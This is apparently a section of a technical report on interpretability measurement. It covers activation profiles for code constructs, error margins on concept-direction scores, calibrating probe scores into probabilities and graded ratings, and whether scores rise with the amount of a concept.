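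- Set A has the target in its role, for example a working "for" loop.
- Set B has the same token in another role, such as the word "for" in a comment, a string or a name.
- Set C is ordinary code, with no particular target.

Wilam recorded each neuron's activation at the first token of the construct. Averaging over set A removes differences between individual prompts, and subtracting the average over set B removes the response to the token itself, leaving the response to the role.

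Set C provides the unit. For each neuron, Wilam computed the ordinary mean and standard deviation separately for 20 kinds of position, which combine four classes of token with five bands of the prompt. Each activation x becomes z = (x − mean) / SD, using the values for its own kind of position. Suppose a neuron averages 3.5 on set A and 1.5 on set B, and its ordinary mean and standard deviation are 1 and 0.5. The two averages become 5 and 1, and the difference, 4, is the neuron's entry in the profile. The ordinary mean cancels in the subtraction as long as both sets use the same kinds of position, so of the two statistics, only the standard deviation affects the entry.

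Wilam then drew the prompts a second time, with the same eight basic code shapes per construct but new names and surroundings. The noise unit is the distance between the two resulting profiles, √(2(1 − cos)), where cos is their cosine similarity. The median cosine across constructs is 0.986, which gives a noise unit of 0.167. Two profiles with a cosine of 0.90 are 0.447 apart, or 2.7 noise units.

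Nine checks come before any interpretation. If either of the two checks for false profiles fails, Wilam's rule is to interpret nothing. Failing any of the other seven only limits which comparisons are safe.

| Check | Result on OpenCoder-1.5B |
|---|---|
| Do two draws of prompts agree? | Median cosine of 0.986 |
| How many prompts does a stable profile need? | Median of 56 out of 720 |
| Does prompt length matter? | Yes, for eight kinds of statement |
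| Does the mix of surrounding factors matter? | Yes, a new mix moved profiles by a median of 2.34 noise units |
| Are the stated error intervals wide enough? | Too narrow for 33 of 188 constructs |
| Do sets A and B have the same neighbouring constructs? | No, for all eight constructs where this applies |
| Does a profile remain after shuffling the A and B labels? | Real profiles were a median of 10.7 times the size of the largest 5% of shuffled ones |
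| Do two halves of one set give a false profile? | Real profiles were a median of 12.8 times the equivalent threshold |
| Does the minimum allowed for a neuron's SD matter? | Hardly, at most 0.035 noise units |

Wilam ran the two checks for false profiles on 31 constructs, and all 31 passed. A separate test had already excluded 19 of the 188 constructs. A construct passed this test if at least 80% of the prompts in both sets had the same token at the measured position, since otherwise the subtraction would compare different tokens. The excluded constructs included assignments, function calls and function definitions, which are among the most common in Python. Many failed because the model's tokenizer merges symbols with their neighbours. For function calls, only 25% of prompts had the same token at that position.

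Wilam also ran the prompts through untrained copies of the model with random weights. Profiles from the two draws still had a median cosine of about 0.71, compared with 0.98 or more for every trained version. Without this baseline, a cosine of 0.7 between repeated measurements might look like good evidence of a real representation.

Wilam compared versions of the model saved during training to find out how small a change the profiles could detect. The median change between neighbouring versions, 1,000 training steps apart, was 8.56 noise units early on and 3.56 later. Changes above one noise unit stand out from the effect of redrawing the prompts, so for nearly every construct, how precisely a change could be dated depended more on the spacing of the saved versions than on noise.

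Standard deviations were a problematic unit for the comparison over training. The raw size of the response fell during training for 148 of the 169 constructs that passed the gate, but the standardised size rose for 144, because the neurons' ordinary spread shrank even faster. For the "for" loop, the raw size fell from 184.5 to 96.0 while the standardised size rose from 239.6 to 251.5. Wilam therefore compares sizes over training in raw units.

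Much of this also applies to directions. The difference between sets A and B is a difference of means, with neurons as the coordinates. For worry, set A could contain messages from worried people, set B texts that use "worried" without expressing worry, such as a dictionary entry, and set C ordinary messages. Researchers could project all three onto the worry direction, standardise the scores by kind of position, redraw the texts and run similar checks. The lists of responsible neurons don't carry over, because a direction spreads across many coordinates. A profile also describes the model's average response to a concept, so it doesn't score individual texts. And Wilam tested one model on one programming language, where a parser can determine a token's role, whereas whether a person is worried is much less clear-cut.

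### Measurement error and the smallest detectable change

Incidental wording makes scores vary even when the concept doesn't. To measure this error, researchers can score two versions of each of, say, 50 messages, with different names, dates and phrasing but the same amount of worry. Suppose the z-scores of the two versions differ with a standard deviation of 0.42 and no average shift. If both versions vary equally and independently, the error in a single reading has a standard deviation of

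0.42 / √2 = 0.30

A reading of 2.0 then has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × 0.30, or about 0.6. The difference between two readings includes the error in both, so the smallest detectable change is 1.96 × 0.42, or about 0.8. A rise from 2.0 to 2.5 could easily be noise. Comparing averages over 16 messages at each time would lower the smallest detectable change to about 0.2, provided the errors are independent.

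The versions have to differ in more than surface details. Wilam's two draws used the same basic code shapes, so the difference between their results reflected only surface variation and understated the error. Wilam therefore based the error intervals on resampling the shapes. Similarly, swapping names in a message about a parcel doesn't show how much the score depends on the message being about a parcel.

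Averaging over more messages can't correct errors in the direction, because every score uses the same direction. One source of error is the random choice of comparison examples, since redrawing them changes the direction. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) shows that the resulting variance falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of comparison examples, whether the direction comes from a trained classifier or the difference of means. Using four times as many examples therefore about halves the typical error from this source. The paper warns that with too few examples, a measure of a concept's influence on a classifier could be 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, where 0.5 means no consistent influence.

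Their analysis keeps the concept examples fixed, but those examples are also a sample. If both groups have variance σ² along some coordinate, the difference of means has variance σ²/n + σ²/N, where n is the number of concept examples. With n = 50, increasing N from 50 to 5,000 lowers this variance only from 0.040σ² to 0.020σ². Researchers can estimate the combined error by resampling both groups, recomputing the direction each time, and rescoring both the new texts and the reference population.

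Estimating the mean and standard deviation from a sample of reference texts adds further error. If the scores follow a bell curve, 25 texts typically give a mean that is off by 0.2 standard deviations and a standard deviation that is off by about 14%. With 1,000 texts, these errors fall to about 0.03 standard deviations and 2%. This error is the easiest to reduce because ordinary texts need no labels.

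A useful report would give the score in a form something like "z = 2.0 ± 0.6 against 1,000 customer messages, smallest detectable change 0.8". It would also include the layer, token positions and pooling method, and list the sources of error that the margin covers.

### Why equal z-scores don't mean equal intensity

A text with z-scores of 2 for both terror and formality is two standard deviations above average on each, but that doesn't mean the two are equally strong in the text. Ordinary texts range from chat messages to contracts, so formality varies a lot, and a letter might have to be very formal to reach a z-score of 2. If hardly any ordinary texts express terror, the terror scores may vary so little that mild unease is enough to reach 2.

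In Martorell and Bianchi's test with opposed instructions, such as to answer in the happiest or least happy way possible, the median gap between the two kinds of answer ranged from 2.0 to 6.7 standard deviations, depending on the concept. A rise of two standard deviations would therefore cover the whole gap for one concept but only 30% of it for another. Scores expressed as a share of this gap wouldn't be comparable in intensity either, because the happiest possible answer may not be as extreme as the most impulsive one.

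Even for a single concept, equal z-scores from different directions can represent different intensities, because any unrelated variation that a direction captures increases the standard deviation of the reference scores. Suppose a severely worried text scores 8 points above average on a direction that measures only worry. If the standard deviation is 4, then z = 2. A second direction that also captures unrelated variation with a standard deviation of 4 has a total standard deviation of √(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7, so the same 8 points give z = 1.4.

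Anthropic's system card reports an answer in which Mythos Preview described something like resistance and added that it was not exactly distress. Scores for concepts related to depression were two standard deviations above their mean (z = 2), but a language model that judged how much emotion the answer expressed gave it 1.2 out of 10. The two numbers don't necessarily conflict, since an answer can be unusual among the model's answers and still contain little of the emotion. To find out what a z of 2 corresponds to on a scale like the judge's, researchers need texts rated on that scale.

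## Turning scores into probabilities and graded ratings

A z-score compares a text's score with the scores of other texts. With labelled texts, researchers can instead fit a function that converts scores to a scale with meaning outside the model. The function can give probabilities if the labels are yes-or-no, or degrees of the concept's presence if they are graded ratings. It does not change the direction used to compute the scores, so it cannot recover distinctions that the scores have lost.

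### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling puts the score s through an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

This is the formula for a logistic probe with the score as its only input. Researchers choose the a and b that give the lowest log loss on a set of calibration texts. With a = 3 and b = −1.5, for example, scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 become probabilities of 18%, 50% and 82%. Raising a makes the curve steeper, and changing b moves it sideways. Temperature scaling is a simpler version that divides a logit by one constant, so it adjusts only the steepness.

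The S-shaped curve is exactly right if the scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, but it may fit badly otherwise. Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It looks for the function f that never decreases and that minimises

Σ (yᵢ − f(sᵢ))²

where y is 1 for a text with the concept and 0 for a text without it. Suppose six messages, in order of their scores, have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The third and fourth are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average, which gives 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. With more texts, it keeps pooling neighbours until the sequence no longer falls anywhere. The example also shows the method's weakness, because it assigns a probability of 100% on the evidence of two messages. Isotonic regression can follow a curve of any rising shape, but it needs more labels to do so reliably.

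A map that always rises doesn't change the ranking of the texts. Afrin and Shihab (2026) point out in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that AUROC therefore stays the same whether the map is good or bad. Isotonic regression can create ties, though, as it did for the third and fourth messages. Calibration doesn't make a readout better at ranking texts, and a high AUROC isn't evidence that the probabilities are right.

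### Why calibration needs new texts

A probe can often separate its training texts perfectly, for instance by scoring every worried text above 0 and all the others below. Platt scaling on those scores would keep making the fitted logistic curve steeper, until almost any positive score gave a probability near 100%. On new texts the groups overlap, and perhaps only 80% of the texts with positive scores are worried. The readout would then be wrong about one in five of the texts it rated near 100%.

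Researchers fit the map from scores to probabilities or ratings on texts that the probe wasn't trained on, and they need a third set to test the result. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, used about 55% of their statements to train probes, 20% to calibrate them and 25% to test them. They put all statements about the same entity, such as a city or a drug, in the same set. If labels are scarce, cross-validation can supply scores from probes that weren't trained on the text being scored, as in Hazenoot and colleagues' stacking method.

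### Calibration error and the Brier score

Expected calibration error groups texts into bins by predicted probability, often ten bins of equal width. For each bin, it takes the gap between the average prediction and the share of texts that really have the concept. The error is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its number of texts:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |share with the concept in bin m − average prediction in bin m|

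Suppose a readout gives 50 messages a 10% probability of worry and another 50 messages a 90% probability. Worry is actually present in 10 of the first 50 (20%) and 35 of the second 50 (70%). The gaps are 0.1 and 0.2, so the calibration error is their average, 0.15.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each prediction and the true label of 0 or 1:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

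For the same 100 messages, the Brier score is 0.21. Changing the predictions to 20% and 70% lowers it to 0.185 and removes the calibration error. But predicting 45% for every message, the overall share of worried messages, also gives a calibration error of zero, even though such a readout can't distinguish worried messages from the rest. Its Brier score is 0.248, worse than the original readout's. For this reason, Afrin and Shihab rely mainly on the Brier score and log loss, and treat calibration error as secondary.

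The error that remains after recalibration, 0.185 in the example, comes partly from cases that nobody could predict and partly from information that the score does not capture. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the second source with a model that has a confidence of 0.8 in every answer. The model is right 80% of the time, and all of its mistakes confuse minutes with hours. Its calibration error is zero, yet anyone who looked at the questions could predict every failure. A worry readout could likewise be right about 80% of the messages in some band of scores and wrong about every sarcastic one. No map from the score alone can correct this, because the sarcastic messages have the same scores as the others.

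### The medical questions

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* tested how a probe's probabilities change with writing style. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote 500 exam questions in four registers: textbook prose, a patient's everyday language, clinical shorthand and internet slang. Each version came with a correct or an incorrect answer. The researchers trained logistic probes to predict whether the answer was correct, using the textbook versions and four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

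The probes' ranking stayed moderately accurate. AUROC averaged 0.775 on new textbook questions and fell by a mean of 0.095 in the other three registers. It fell more, by 0.12 and 0.21, on questions from two other exam collections. The probabilities were poorly calibrated even on the new textbook questions. The table gives the medical study's expected calibration error, averaged over the four models.

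| Register | Raw | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.231 | 0.086 | 0.094 |
| Patient | 0.377 | 0.151 | 0.318 |
| Clinical note | 0.356 | 0.135 | 0.215 |
| Colloquial | 0.400 | 0.166 | 0.308 |
| Mean | 0.341 | 0.135 | 0.234 |

Platt scaling removed more than half of the calibration error. Isotonic regression removed less, probably because it overfitted the small calibration set of about 100 texts. Only one of the 16 combinations of model and register had an expected calibration error below 0.05, the usual threshold for good calibration. But that threshold is hard to meet with a test set this small. If 100 texts were spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated probe would have an expected calibration error of about 0.10, because each bin would hold only ten texts. Some of the error left after Platt scaling may therefore be noise,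 though the error before scaling is far too large to be noise alone.

The best cutoff varied more across types of text than the calibration error suggests. For Llama-3-8B, the raw probability that best separated correct from incorrect answers was 0.64 in textbook prose, 0.97 in patients' language, 1.00 in clinical notes and 0.04 in slang. The researchers chose these cutoffs on the test questions, so the exact values are unreliable, but a cutoff set on textbook prose would clearly fail on slang. For one question about p-values, the Llama probe gave the incorrect answer a probability of 1.000 and the correct one 0.003. Platt scaling changed these to 0.795 and 0.249, which are less extreme but still rank the incorrect answer higher.

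Calibrating with a few labels from the new setting can work better than reusing a map fitted carefully on the old one. Afrin and Shihab tested 1,176 transfers of a calibration map from one type of task to another, using confidence scores that language models stated in words. Platt scaling fitted on the old task made calibration worse in 34% of cases, compared with 9% for temperature scaling fitted to 16 labels from the new task. They also proved that without further assumptions, no method can guarantee calibration in a new setting from unlabelled texts alone, because two settings can have identical texts and scores and differ only in which texts have the right label.

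### How common the concept is

A calibrated probability depends on the concept's prevalence, the share of texts that have it. Suppose researchers calibrate a worry readout on 1,000 worried messages and 1,000 others. One narrow band of scores contains 90 worried messages and 10 others, so the correct probability in that band is 0.9. They then use the readout on 10,000 customer messages, 100 of which are worried. If each group's scores are distributed as before, the band will contain 9 of the worried messages (9%) and 99 of the 9,900 others (1%). The correct probability in the band is now 9 out of 108, or about 0.08.

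The general correction uses odds, which are p / (1 − p). If the prevalence changes from π to π′, then

new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

In the example, the old odds are 0.9/0.1 = 9. The prevalence odds change from 1 to 1/99, so the new odds are 9/99, or 0.091, which is a probability of 0.083. With Platt scaling, the correction adds the logarithm of the ratio of new to old prevalence odds to b. This lowers b by 4.6 here and leaves a unchanged.

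Researchers rarely know the concept's exact prevalence in the new texts. They can estimate it by labelling a random sample of those texts, or from unlabelled scores with an iterative method that Afrin and Shihab included in their comparison. The method starts with a guess at the prevalence, uses it to correct all the probabilities, takes their average as the next guess, and repeats until the guess barely changes.

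The correction matters because researchers often build balanced test sets. In the medical study, every question had one correct and one incorrect version, so even a perfect calibration on that set would hold only where half of the answers are correct. The correction also works only if scores within each group have the same distribution in real use as in the calibration set. If the unworried messages in the calibration set were all bland statements about parcels, but those in real use include angry complaints, more unworried messages may fall into the high band, and 0.08 would be too high. AUROC and Cohen's d don't show the effect of prevalence, because both compare the two groups regardless of their sizes.

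### Probes that predict whether a verdict is right

In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to minimise the Brier score directly, which avoided a separate calibration step. Predicting the true probability gives the lowest expected Brier score, so this training rewards good calibration. They applied the probes to language models acting as judges, which compare two answers and choose the better one. Each probe took the judge's activation at the last token and predicted whether the verdict would match the reference label. The judges had stated their uncertainty before giving a verdict, so the probes could use those statements.

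They compared the probes with the judges' stated confidence and with the share of ten repeated runs that gave the majority verdict. The table shows expected calibration error, averaged over six judges. The probes trained on other examples from the PPE collections and none from JudgeBench or RewardBench.

| Test set | Probe | Stated confidence | Majority of ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
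| PPE Preference | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| JudgeBench | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| RewardBench | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The probes did best on three of the four sets and used about a tenth as much computation as repeated runs. On RewardBench they were clearly worse than the judges' own stated confidence. Radharapu and colleagues explain that RewardBench is easier, so judges that are always very confident happen to be right, while the probes are too cautious. A change in prevalence would also make the probes too cautious, because a probe trained where verdicts are often wrong will give probabilities that are too low where nearly all verdicts are right. A prevalence correction might have helped.

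These results show that activations can yield good estimates of the probability that a verdict is correct. Because the labels record only whether the judge chose correctly, the results don't show how strongly it prefers one answer to the other.

### A calibrated probability is not the model's own confidence

Dies and colleagues, who study beliefs in language models, warn against treating a probe's probabilities as the model's own confidence. If a probe gives a statement a 90% probability of being true, the model is not necessarily 90% sure of it. They trained probes on 12 models to sort statements into true, false and neither. For example, "The city of Surat is located in India" is true, and "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates" is neither, because both places are invented. They then turned each probe's raw scores into three probabilities, one per class, by fitting a multinomial logistic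 regression, a version of Platt scaling for more than two classes.

Calibration makes these outputs match observed frequencies, but Dies and colleagues caution that a calibrated output of 0.9 isn't necessarily the model's credence, or degree of belief. Suppose a model represents a popular myth exactly as it represents well-known facts. If 90% of the statements with such activations in the researchers' dataset are true, a calibrated probe gives the myth 0.9. That number depends on the share of these statements that are false, so adding more such myths to the dataset would lower it without any change in the model.

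They also tested whether the probabilities were consistent with each other, as a rational person's beliefs would be. For pairs of statements, they probed each statement alone and then a combined sentence of the form "Given x, P." In every model and domain, at most 0.21% of the pairs satisfied all the rules of their three-valued probability theory exactly. Most violations were small, though. The typical adjustment needed to satisfy the rules was 1.5 percentage points per probability for city locations, 5.2 for medical indications and 6.2 for word definitions.

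Graded belief stability is the share of other statements that can follow "Given" without pushing a belief below a threshold. Different ways of estimating it ranked beliefs similarly but gave quite different values. The ranking partly matched behaviour. When a simulated user challenged beliefs that had matched probabilities, the less stable ones shifted more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and domain, though the difference was clearly above zero in only 11. The order of such scores may therefore be informative about a model even when their absolute values depend on the method.

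If human readers labeled the messages for worry, a calibrated score of 0.9 is an estimate of how often readers would call a message with that score worried, not of how certain the model is.

### Why a calibrated probability is not an intensity

Suppose that scores rise with worry, and that a faintly uneasy message scores 0.5, a message about a late parcel scores 2, and a message about a scan scores 4. The Platt curve from the start of this section, with a = 3 and b = −1.5, converts these scores to probabilities of 0.50, 0.989 and 0.99997. All three probabilities may be perfectly calibrated, but those for the parcel and the scan differ by only about one percentage point, because both writers are almost certainly worried.

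An ordinal model estimates the level of worry instead. Let the levels be 0 for none, 1 for mild, 2 for moderate and 3 for severe. The model has a single slope a and a threshold tₖ for each level above 0:

P(level is at least k) = 1 / (1 + e^−a(s − tₖ))

With a slope of 3 and thresholds of 0.5, 2 and 4, a score of 2 gives a probability of 0.989 for at least mild worry, 0.5 for at least moderate worry and 0.002 for severe worry. Adding these probabilities gives an expected level of about 1.5.

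| Score | Probability of any worry | Expected level, 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.989 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.99997 | 2.5 |

The probability of any worry is the first of the ordinal model's three curves, since 3(s − 0.5) = 3s − 1.5. The other two curves add thresholds for moderate and severe worry, which can only be estimated from graded labels because yes-or-no labels record only whether any worry is present.

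Because 0.99997 is still larger than 0.989, we could undo the Platt curve and recover each score as a logit, which is 10.5 for the scan and 4.5 for the parcel. A logit measures how strongly the score favours "worried" over "not worried", but equal steps in the logit are not necessarily equal steps in worry.

### Fitting scores to graded ratings

Ordinal regression chooses the slope and thresholds that make the observed ratings most probable. The levels don't have to be evenly spaced; in the example, the moderate range covers 2 units of score and the mild range only 1.5. The expected level, however, treats the steps as equal, so a cautious report would give the probability of each level. The version above is called proportional-odds regression because it uses the same slope for every threshold. It fits badly if a score separates mild worry from none sharply but barely separates severe worry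 from moderate.

Isotonic regression also works with ratings instead of 0 or 1 labels. If five messages in order of score have ratings of 0, 3, 2, 6 and 9, it averages the second and third because they are out of order, and returns 0, 2.5, 2.5, 6 and 9. Dey and colleagues note that minimizing squared error estimates the expected rating, just as it estimates the probability when labels are binary.

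Neither method can recover an ordering that the scores don't contain. Suppose all worried messages score 4, however severe the worry, and raters put a third of them at each of the levels 1, 2 and 3. The best ordinal model then gives each of these messages an expected level of 2.

Predictions also vary less than the ratings they are fitted to. Suppose ratings average 4 with a standard deviation of 2.5 and have a correlation of 0.6 with the score. For a text that scores two standard deviations above average, a straight-line fit predicts a rating of 4 + 0.6 × 2 × 2.5 = 7, whereas it would predict 9 if the correlation were perfect. The prediction of 7 is correct on average, but a weak readout will seldom predict extreme ratings, even if raters often give them.

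A plain correlation can't show whether the fitted numbers match the ratings, because it ignores differences in scale. Fabozzi, Kim and Goetzmann (2026), in *Beyond Sentiment Classification*, use the concordance correlation coefficient:

CCC = 2rσₓσᵧ / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + (x̄ − ȳ)²)

where r is Pearson's correlation and σ stands for a standard deviation. If ratings average 50 with a standard deviation of 20, and a readout always reports exactly half the rating, r is 1 but the concordance is only 0.36. This makes concordance a useful check on ratings, much as calibration error is a check on probabilities.

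### When raters disagree or use part of the scale

The fitted scale depends on the raters' habits. Suppose two people rate worry from 0 to 3. The first has thresholds of 0.5, 2 and 4 on the score, while the second, who is more reluctant to give high ratings, has thresholds of 1, 3 and 6. With a slope of 3, a text that scores 2.5 has an expected rating of about 1.8 from the first person and 1.2 from the second. Fitting one set of thresholds to both would give about 1.5, which is too low for the first person and too high for the second. With enough ratings from each person, researchers can fit separate thresholds for each and a shared slope.

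Averaging ratings is simpler but discards information about disagreement. Fabozzi and colleagues had two people rate short phrases from 0 to 100 for each of eight emotions and used the mean. A phrase that both rated 50 therefore has the same mean as one rated 0 and 100. For an ambiguous message such as "Well, that's my life over, then", the disagreement is the most informative part of the ratings, and a single number around the middle would be wrong whether the writer was joking or not. Fitting an ordinal model to the individual ratings preserves the spread. But the model predicts ratings from the score alone, so it gives an ambiguous message and a moderately worried one the same spread if their scores are equal.

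Sometimes whole groups of raters disagree. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) used news summaries that three experts and five crowd workers had each rated from 1 to 5. On fluency, the agreement between the crowd and the experts was −0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, so the two groups disagreed more than random ratings would. A readout fitted to one group's fluency ratings would be wrong by the other's standard. Calibration can't determine which ratings to use, so researchers have to choose, and Haldar and colleagues chose the median expert rating.

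A language model can rate thousands of texts cheaply, but it may use only a few points of the scale. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) tested how a model turns ten intensity words into numbers. The model used only five typical values. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all became 0.50, and "drastically" and "dramatically" both became 0.70. The rank correlation with the intended order was still 0.845. If a model judge rates texts this coarsely, a regression fitted to its ratings will learn to treat mild and somewhat stronger cases as equal, even if the activations distinguish them. Researchers could have people rate a small sample of the same texts to measure how much the judge compresses the scale, then stretch its ratings before using them.

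### Graded ratings from few labels

Human ratings are expensive, so the number of labels a method needs matters. *CORDIAL* (Wang, Wang and Halgamuge, 2026) presents a method for settings where labels are expensive. It calibrates the probabilities a model gives to each answer on a rating scale and doesn't use activations. These probabilities are typically overconfident. In the paper's tests, the models gave their top answer an average probability of 0.92 to 0.96, but the main model was right about only 66 to 75% of Amazon reviews and 32% of video transcripts.

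CORDIAL corrects the outputs with five numbers. A temperature softens the probabilities, an offset d shifts the ratings up or down, and a gain g stretches or compresses them. A concentration κ sets how widely the corrected rating spreads, and a strength sets how far to trust the model over the overall mix of ratings. In one of its two forms, the method takes the mean m of the model's softened probabilities and gives each level z a weight of

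e^(−κ(z − c)²), where c = gm + d

For example, suppose one to five stars are numbered from 0 to 4. If the model's mean is 2, or three stars, a gain of 1.2 and an offset of 0.3 move the centre to 2.7. With κ = 1, four stars then becomes the most probable rating at 52%, followed by three stars at 35%. Wang and colleagues proved that, for a given set of five numbers, the correction never turns a higher reading into a lower prediction.

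They averaged over many plausible values of the five numbers instead of using a single estimate, and combined the result with simpler methods, including proportional-odds regression. The table gives the average log loss on music reviews and video transcripts. Dirichlet calibration is a flexible alternative that fits 30 numbers for five levels and 56 for seven.

| Method | Music, 20 labels | Music, 200 labels | Video, 20 labels | Video, 200 labels |
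|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected model | 1.34 | 1.34 | 5.81 | 5.81 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.69 | 0.54 | 1.68 | 1.66 |
| Ordinal regression | 0.79 | 0.45 | 1.54 | 1.19 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.98 | 0.45 | 2.02 | 1.22 |
| CORDIAL | 0.47 | 0.42 | 1.33 | 1.17 |

A log loss of 0.47 means that the method gave the true rating a typical probability of 62%, compared with 26% for the uncorrected model. CORDIAL had the lowest loss in 76 of 80 settings with 5 to 100 labels. Dirichlet calibration needed 500 to 2,000 labels, depending on the dataset, to clearly outperform it. Most of the benefit of a flexible map therefore requires more ratings than most projects would collect. Wang and colleagues also fitted a separate offset for each reviewer, which improved predictions when at least eleven earlier texts by that reviewer were available.

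The form described above needs only one number per text, so a projection could in principle replace the model's mean rating. The form's offset, gain and spread would then serve much the same purpose as the thresholds and slope of an ordinal model. Wang and colleagues didn't test this, and their results don't show how many labels an activation score would need.

### Fitting activations to human ratings

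Few studies seem to have fitted activation scores directly to people's ratings of how intense a concept is in a text. Haldar and colleagues did something similar, but with ratings of summary quality. They had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 judge 1,600 summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. For each criterion, they fitted an ordinal regression to activations from a late layer, at the last token before the model gave its rating. They trained each regression on 1,280 summaries and tested it on the other 320.

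The fitted ratings agreed with the experts' medians at 0.52 to 0.68 across the two models and four criteria. Using a few dozen sparse autoencoder latents instead of the whole activation gave similar agreement, 0.54 to 0.69. Activations can therefore be used to produce ratings on a five-point scale that agree with people's ratings well above chance. However, the training and test sets both contained summaries of the same articles by the same 16 systems, which may have raised the agreement. An activation just before a rating may also partly reflect the rating that follows.

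In *Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict ordered labels for images, such as a person's age group, the severity of an eye disease or the aesthetic quality of a picture. With a prompt that explained the scale, the Spearman correlation between predicted and true labels was between 0.76 and 0.94 across three models and four tasks. These figures are somewhat too high because they come from whichever layer did best on the test images. The results show that a linear probe can recover order when trained on ordered labels, but not whether it can rank correctly when trained on yes-or-no labels.

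The closest evidence for emotion concerns single words. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) projected a model's representations of 44,728 words onto directions for valence, which is how pleasant something is, and arousal, which is how activating it is. The projections had a correlation with people's ratings of 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) fitted a regression to human ratings of up to 13,915 words and reached correlations of 0.73 for valence and 0.58 for arousal, but it used older, fixed word vectors rather than a language model's activations. Arousal is closer to intensity than valence is, so its weaker results are discouraging, though a single word gives little sign of how agitated the person using it is.

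Suitable ratings of whole texts exist. Fabozzi and colleagues' collection has 1,177 phrases rated from 0 to 100 for anger, anxiety, fear and five other emotions. They also mention older collections of headlines and tweets with graded ratings. They fine-tuned two language models on their phrases to output the ratings, which raised the concordance for fear from 0.58 to 0.81 in the larger model. Researchers could instead run the same phrases through an unmodified model, project the activations onto a fear direction, fit an ordinal or isotonic map from the projections to the ratings on some of the phrases, and test it on the rest.

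## Whether the score rises with the amount of the concept

Researchers derive most concept directions from yes-or-no contrasts, so they have to test separately whether the directions track degree. In the basic test, they vary the amount of the concept and check whether the score rises. But "amount" can mean several things, and a score can track one of them without tracking the others. Researchers have not yet compared projections with people's ratings of whole texts, so the evidence on degree comes from less direct tests.

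| What increases | Less | More |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the text | One worried sentence in a ten-sentence email | Seven worried sentences in a ten-sentence email |
| Severity | "I'm a bit worried about the scan." | "I'm terrified about the scan." |
| Certainty | "I keep thinking about the scan." | "I'm a bit worried about the scan." |
| Relevance to the next words | "I'm worried about the scan. Anyway, what's the capital of Peru?" | "I'm worried about the scan. What if it's bad news?" |

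The score may also depend on how relevant the concept is to the text that comes next, because training adjusts a model's activations to help predict text. For example, a writer may stay just as worried while the score for worry falls because the text has moved to another subject.

### Share of the text

Hazenoot and colleagues used artificial paragraphs to test whether the score rises with the share of sentences about a topic, such as the environment. Each paragraph mixed k sentences about the topic with 10 − k sentences about other things. They made 30 paragraphs for each k from 0 to 10, or 330 per topic, from sentences they hadn't used for training. They put each paragraph into a wrapper and scored it as if it were a single sentence. The table gives the range of Spearman correlations between score and k across the twelve combinations of model and topic. The second row uses whichever pooling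 method was most accurate at detecting the topic in single sentences.

| Readout | All ten-sentence paragraphs | Only those with k from 1 to 9 | All five-sentence paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, mean pooling | 0.82 to 0.93 | 0.76 to 0.91 | 0.77 to 0.90 |
| Probe, best pooling for detection | 0.61 to 0.89 | 0.50 to 0.83 | 0.72 to 0.86 |
| Mean of five concept vectors | 0.41 to 0.83 | 0.15 to 0.79 | 0.64 to 0.83 |

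A readout can be excellent at detecting a concept and still track its share of a paragraph very poorly. With Gemma-4-31B, the mean of five concept vectors detected single environmental sentences with an AUROC of 0.983, the highest this method reached for any model and topic. Yet on environmental paragraphs, its correlation with k was 0.41 overall and only 0.15 among paragraphs with one to nine environmental sentences. A readout that gave 0 to paragraphs with no environmental sentences and 1 to all others would have an overall correlation of 0.50, even though it would score paragraphs with one such sentence the same as those with nine.

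The mean-pooled probe does well partly because its score in this test is an average over tokens, plus a constant. The score is a logit, and every step from the averaged activations to the logit is linear. Suppose all sentences are equally long, every token in an environmental sentence scores 4, and every other token scores 0. A ten-sentence paragraph with k environmental sentences then scores 0.4k, which correlates perfectly with k, even if a sentence about a recycling bin and one about an oil spill both score 4. Any good detector's average score should rise with the share of environmental sentences, so the high correlations don't show whether the probe measures severity.

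On environmental paragraphs, last-token probes reached only 0.70 to 0.80, compared with 0.90 to 0.93 for mean pooling, although the last token was better for detection in all four models. In most of the wrappers, the model is asked whether the text contains environmental content, and the right answer is "yes" whether k is 3 or 9. The activation just before the answer may therefore change little between k = 3 and k = 9.

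Asking the model how much of a concept the text contained, rather than whether it was present, didn't obviously help. The question in the wrapper for the social concept vectors was how much social content the text had, while the question in the governance wrappers was whether the text discussed governance. The correlations averaged 0.74 for both topics. The comparison is weak because the topics differ as well as the questions.

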